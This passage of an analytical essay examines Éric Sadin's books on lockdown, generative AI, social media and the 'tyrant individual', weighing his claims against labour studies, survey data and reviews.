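His five-year prediction has done better, though it is too vague to score. In 2025 the evidence on jobs was mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had practically no effect on pay or hours. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work.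 The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced tasks, while employment held up where it mostly assisted people. AI had therefore stopped complementing only some workers.

By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In programming, the division of labour has changed about as fast as Sadin expected.

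Sadin was less accurate about how work would change. His examples in 2020 were systems that assess job candidates and direct warehouse workers' movements. The upheaval came from systems that write, and in 2024 he told Sarchman that the jobs of journalists, translators, lawyers and teachers were among those in danger. He also argued that the usual cycle, in which technology destroys some occupations and creates others, had ended because no reserve of new occupations was left. In 2020 he had worried less about job losses than about how machines would organise work.

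### From the metaverse to ChatGPT

*La Vie spectrale* began as a book about lockdown. Sadin told Sarchman that he had meant to study how life turned into pixels during the pandemic, when people held government summits and birthday parties at a distance, and then Facebook's decision in October 2021 to rename itself Meta. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was betting on the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Sadin saw this as an attempt to make lockdown's life at a distance permanent. In *La vida espectral*, a review of the book, Hartwig Acosta (2024) highlights Sadin's claim that human bodies are becoming ever more immobile while a huge market grows around the appearance of avatars, the figures that represent people on screen.

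Most people rejected the metaverse. Meta's virtual-reality division made operating losses of about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024. Once the rules allowed it, people went back to bars and offices and showed little interest in putting on headsets to meet as avatars. If lockdown had trained them to prefer life at a distance, the metaverse should have been easy to sell.

ChatGPT appeared while Sadin was still writing, and he reworked the book to include it. He then made generative AI, which produces text and images on request, the subject of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, which L'échappée published on 3 October 2025. The Spanish edition, *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), opens with a fable about nightingales that learn to sing by listening to their elders and take joy in competing. One morning some of them announce a machine that will compose for them. Nearly all the birds rush to use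 it, saying that it will free their time for other things, but nobody ever finds out what those things are.

The loss he describes has changed since lockdown. On a video call, people lose each other's physical presence but still speak for themselves, which they no longer do when they ask a chatbot to write a letter of condolence. Sadin thinks first-person speech is the basis of thought and freedom, and he contrasts it with text that a system assembles from probabilities. He argues that such systems also take over image-making and much of service-sector work. Libération (2025) reported in an October interview that he regards this as a major turning point in the human condition.

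Sadin has also had to change his explanation, because the state imposed lockdown, whereas hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT voluntarily. He now blames two centuries of utilitarianism, by which he means a habit of judging everything by its practical benefit, and industrial work that had already deprived people of the use of their abilities. This explanation does not depend on the pandemic. Besonías (2026), in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, objects that Sadin treats people as passive victims and forgets what technical progress did for medicine, food and working conditions.

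The book's boldest claim is that people never recover the abilities they give up, except at the margins. The years after lockdown offer only indirect evidence about this, since they concern habits and contacts more than skills, but they do show recovery. People met again, and young French pupils' scores came back. Generative AI could still turn out differently because, unlike lockdown, it has no end date that a government can announce. Sadin increasingly worries about the young. In an interview with La Nación during a visit to Buenos Aires in November 2026, he accused adults of abandoning their children to generative AI. The Dutch test results give him some support, since they show how little many children learn without a teacher in the room, but those children had no chatbot to teach them or do their homework.

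## How does L'Ère de l'individu tyran account for the society the pandemic struck?

In Sadin's view, lockdown separated people who already shared very little. In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020), he attributes this to two centuries of broken promises, which had taught them to trust nobody, and to phones and social networks, which then gave them the impression that they no longer needed to trust anyone. COVID-19 plays a small part in this history and appears mainly at the end of the book.

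### Two centuries of disappointment

The promise was liberal individualism, the eighteenth-century doctrine that people should be free to follow their own judgement. Sadin treats the English philosopher John Locke as its founder. In *Comentario a Eric Sadin*, a review of the Spanish edition, Matilla and Horcajo (2025) point out that Locke's free individual still lived in a society with common values.

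In his introduction, Sadin describes two failures of this promise. Nineteenth-century industry brought extreme inequality and degrading work. After 1945 the democracies tried again, this time with welfare systems and public services, but in the mid-1970s companies began to move production abroad and lay off workers in large numbers. Sadin regards this as a collective wound that later generations inherited. He thinks people had almost stopped believing politicians by the time governments of the 1990s promised to reconcile private enterprise with fairness.

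Sadin's dating of the decline in trust does not fit every country. In American surveys, the share of people who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to just over a third in 1974. Most of that decline came before the layoffs, and Vietnam and Watergate explain it better.

Several of Sadin's later examples are political too. He told Olivera Mazzini (2022), of the Uruguayan weekly Brecha, that four things had sped up the loss of trust in this century: the attacks of September 2001, the Iraq war and the story governments told to justify it, the financial crisis of 2008, and harsh new management methods. His example of the last is France Télécom, where about thirty employees killed themselves while the company was trying to cut thousands of jobs. In the book's chapter *Twitter*, which the magazine Nueva Sociedad reprinted, Sadin (2022) adds the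 European constitution. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, but their governments disregarded the result.

Meanwhile, people had adopted their employers' outlook. During the 1980s managers began asking staff to be creative instead of just carrying out orders, which also made failure the employee's fault. In the 1990s this outlook became a way of life, and its heroes were people who seemed to have succeeded alone. Sadin mentions company founders, architects, pastry chefs and Gérard d'Aboville, who rowed across the Pacific in 1991.

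### A phone in every hand

Sadin thinks the internet and the mobile phone, which both spread in the late 1990s, made this self-reliance feel real. Apple put an "i" in front of its product names, and in 2006 Time magazine named "You" its person of the year. The smartphone then combined a constant connection, a touch screen and apps that offered advice. Sadin told Ríos that technoliberalism had eventually produced a "liberalism of the self".

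This feeling of power grew while people were losing control of their working lives, a combination Sadin calls explosive. An Uber driver might take orders from an app all day, then call a minister a fool on Twitter that evening. The driver feels powerful, but his pay and hours stay the same.

The tyrant individual is the product of both experiences. Believing that others have repeatedly deceived them, such people now rely only on their own perception and treat themselves as the sole source of rules, though they rule over no one else. Ouellet compares the figure with the narcissist whom the American historian Christopher Lasch described in the 1970s. The narcissist withdrew into private life to enjoy what consumer society offered, while the tyrant cannot get the gratification it promised and takes revenge online.

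Phones alone cannot have caused the distrust of institutions, since Danes use the same phones as the French and trust their institutions far more. Sadin's account allows for such differences because it treats disappointment as another necessary cause, and he attributes French revolts partly to a tradition dating back to 1789. But if so, national history matters more than his description of a worldwide change suggests.

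### What the "like" gave people

Sadin thinks platforms change people, and his account of Facebook's "like" button shows how. He told Ríos that social networks took off in the late 2000s, when most people felt useless and socially invisible. Facebook let them show themselves to others and rewarded them with a thumbs-up.

A cashier whom nobody thanks at work might post a photograph of a cake she has baked and get twenty likes. The next time she bakes, she might take the picture before anyone cuts the cake. In passages quoted by Occhuzzi, another reviewer of the Spanish edition, Sadin writes that an experience now seems too poor unless people tell others about it as it happens. Because everyone can see how many likes a post gets, users also compete for reputation, and he compares their need for approval to a need for heroin. Facebook profits from the cashier's visits, but her job is no better.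 Sadin calls this a capitalism of catharsis, which sells people relief from their frustrations without addressing the causes.

This plausibly explains why attention might take the place of better conditions, but not why people wanted likes in the first place. People enjoy approval whether or not society has neglected them. Facebook's first users, in 2004, were Harvard students, who were not a neglected group.

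Sadin argues that Twitter then gave people with this sense of self-importance a place to vent their anger. Its short messages favoured assertion over argument, and users could address presidents and film stars as equals, though they almost never got a reply. He thinks people came to mistake speaking for taking action. His main example is that a great many people express distress about climate change, but few start anything that would reduce it.

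### A totalitarianism without a ruler

Sadin told Olivera Mazzini that the phrase "collective isolation" is a deliberate contradiction in terms. People in this state no longer expect to achieve anything together, so each claims whatever rights they think they are owed. One of his examples is parents who reject biology lessons because of what they have found on YouTube and regard science as just another opinion.

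Sadin calls the political result permanent ungovernability. Large numbers of people have no faith in an order they consider unjust, and refuse to let anyone speak for them. Those at the top still hold office but feel insecure, while those below feel strong. Sadin sees this in the yellow vests, the French movement that began in November 2018 as a protest against fuel taxes and went on to demand citizens' referendums on almost any subject.

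He prefers this term to "populism", which he told Ríos implies common aspirations and strong leaders with the approval of crowds. But his introduction describes populist surges around the world and a sudden passion for leaders who promised a better future. Almost 63 million Americans voted for Donald Trump in 2016, which suggests more agreement than the idea that people trust only themselves would predict.

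Sadin also describes a "totalitarianism of the multitude", which arises unplanned from below when so many people treat their own view as law that they can no longer understand one another. The name is hard to justify, since a totalitarian state imposes one doctrine, while Sadin describes millions of conflicting ones. He calls the isolation itself totalitarian, whereas Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher he cites in the Twitter chapter, thought isolation prepared people for totalitarian rule.

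### Where the pandemic comes in

The introduction describes the 2010s as a finished period, and no chapter title mentions the virus. The Twitter chapter refers to the turbulent start of the 2020s, but the troubles it lists are insecure work, inequality, shrinking public services and environmental damage.

COVID-19 matters in two places in L'Ère de l'individu tyran. At the end of the fifth and last part, Sadin writes that a new kind of fascism will probably emerge in the "post-coronavirus" years. He calls it atomised individual fascism because it would come from a multitude of resentful people determined to get their share at any cost, with no party or state imposing an ideology. The conclusion opens with lockdown. According to Matilla and Horcajo, Sadin observes that confined people felt a need to express themselves and could each find a theory online to confirm what they already thought.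 The pandemic therefore illustrates an existing habit and may make its consequences worse, but it does not cause the loss of a common world.

In 2022, Sadin told de las Heras (2022), of the Spanish magazine Ethic, that lockdown had intensified the use of digital tools, extended them to activities nobody had imagined doing remotely, and made it seem normal to do things without being physically together. He calls this generalised telesociability. In another interview that year, he told Olivera Mazzini that lockdown had deepened collective isolation by suspending physical contact and strengthening people's sense that they could not count on society. The second reason is doubtful for France, where the state was covering the wages of more than eight million furloughed employees in April 2020. Sadin added that the book had come out during the pandemic, so the pandemic's effects on people were only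 then starting to become clear.

Some readers gave the virus a larger role than Sadin did. Occhuzzi describes collective isolation as a legacy of the pandemic, whereas the book discusses it among the changes of the 2010s.

Sadin's prediction about fascism is hard to test. When Carmona asked in June 2022 whether it was coming true, with Europe at war, Sadin talked about ungovernability and mentioned neither fascism nor the war. The fascism he predicts has no party, leader or programme, so it lacks most of what historians look for. Killings by lone, embittered men might count as evidence, but the introduction already describes such attacks in the 2010s, so more of them after 2020 would not show anything new.

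### Why he rejects "surveillance capitalism"

Sadin objects to Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" partly over the question of responsibility. He told Ríos that denouncing only the technology giants excuses users from their share of the blame, because their endless posting has made people deaf to one another. He prefers to speak of a capitalism that administers people's well-being by interpreting what they do and offering to make each moment more comfortable. The tyrant individual is an eager customer of this system rather than the victim that "surveillance" suggests.

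Sadin differs less from Zuboff than he implies. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she also argued that companies had moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. His claim that only states use surveillance for disciplinary control conflicts with his own account of Amazon's warehouses.

### Obeying machines, refusing everyone else

After a decade of warning that people would obey machines, Sadin wrote a book about people who obey nobody. He told Ríos that, having criticised the industry, he wanted to examine what constant use of its products did to people's minds.

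The two arguments fit together if people reject orders given in everyone's name but accept advice that seems made for them. A navigation app offers a driver the best route for his own trip, so following it feels like getting his own way, whereas a teacher who says that vaccines work is addressing the whole class. In Ouellet's reading, the tyrant accepts no authority except technology. Taking orders from software at work may also lead people to reject other authority, if they look for somewhere to assert themselves afterwards.

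In Sadin's theory of AI's power to state the truth, a machine's statement leads to action. In the Twitter chapter, he argues that people wrongly attribute the same power to their own posts, as if repeating something often enough would make it happen. This suggests that people's words are losing their effect as machines' statements gain it.

Sadin offers no way to tell when people will obey and when they will refuse. The tyrant individual resents anything that comes from the state and serves everyone, which would explain why most French people didn't use StopCovid. But if they had all installed it, his earlier theory would have explained that just as easily.

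### Testimony, refusal and public money

In the book's conclusion, Sadin proposes a politics of testimony, in which people describe what is done to them in workplaces, schools and hospitals. Matilla and Horcajo explain that this would bring hidden suffering to public attention, and that Sadin wants all citizens to take part.

Testimony and the complaints he deplores are both accounts of personal suffering, so the difference between them isn't obvious. His comments to Ríos on the MeToo movement suggest one. He approved of women exposing an unjust order that had passed for normal, but objected when accusations became personal and people took pain as proof instead of relying on legal procedures. On this view, useful testimony describes conditions that others can check and change. But the women who spoke out named particular men, and without those names others often could not have checked their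 accounts.

Sadin wrote his next book, *Faire sécession* (2021), in response to readers who kept asking what they should do. In it, he does not share the hope, common after the COVID crisis, that a stronger welfare state would bring about a fairer world. According to Ouellet, he also rejects insurrection and a retreat to national sovereignty. Yaccar (2023), presenting the Spanish edition in Página/12, describes a "culture of refusal" directed at anything that treats people as instruments, which would include the systems that give workers their orders.

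Sadin proposes to "institutionalise the alternative" by using public money to support collectives in education, health care, culture and crafts that care less about profit and more about what their members can do. Ouellet compares them to the *zones à défendre*, sites that French activists occupy to block building projects. Sadin told de las Heras that he prefers this to a universal basic income, and that choosing another way of life should not require heroism. He suggests funding the collectives by taxing financial transactions and the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

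Yaccar wrote just after Argentina elected Javier Milei, who had campaigned with a chainsaw to symbolize his planned cuts to public spending. She found Sadin's diagnosis more convincing than his remedy, which seemed to her a distant utopia.

### Who would act?

Ouellet likewise accepts the diagnosis but not the remedy. He asks how people who have already withdrawn from society could rebuild it. He argues that Sadin, by leaving social classes out of the analysis, seems to expect collectives to form out of goodwill and never come into conflict. The collectives would need the state, which Sadin never analyses. Ouellet thinks only the nation-state is strong enough to confront global technology and finance. He also asks which group would carry out the project.

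In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020), Sadin denies that society divides into two coherent camps. He sees only people who are satisfied with the present order and people who reject it, for reasons too varied to guide a common policy. He would therefore say that no single class can lead, and that anyone can start acting where they work or live. He did something like this himself in February 2025, when he organised a counter-summit on AI, according to the publisher's notice for *Penser à temps* (2025), a collection of his articles and interviews.

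This does not answer the objection about the state. In the Twitter chapter, Sadin calls it a mistake to look first to institutions for change, but only a parliament can tax Google and pass the money to a village workshop. Someone would have to win an election on that programme, despite opposition from companies with a great deal to lose.

Occhuzzi, who wants the analysis to still include class, disputes Sadin's claim that society is atomised. Sadin's examples include Tahrir Square in 2011, the yellow vests and the Chilean uprising of 2019, which were all collective movements. People who believe the Earth is flat also hold meetings. Sadin responds in the book that the destructive phase of protest never leads to a constructive one.

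Chile's experience partly supports Sadin. Protesters won a 2020 referendum on replacing the constitution, but voters rejected both drafts, in 2022 and 2023. Argentina's experience better supports Occhuzzi. When Carmona asked about Ni Una Menos, the movement against violence towards women that spread through social networks from 2015, Sadin replied that such politicisation mostly produced a flood of words. By then its activists had helped win the legalisation of abortion, which the Argentine Senate approved in December 2020, about two months after his book came out.
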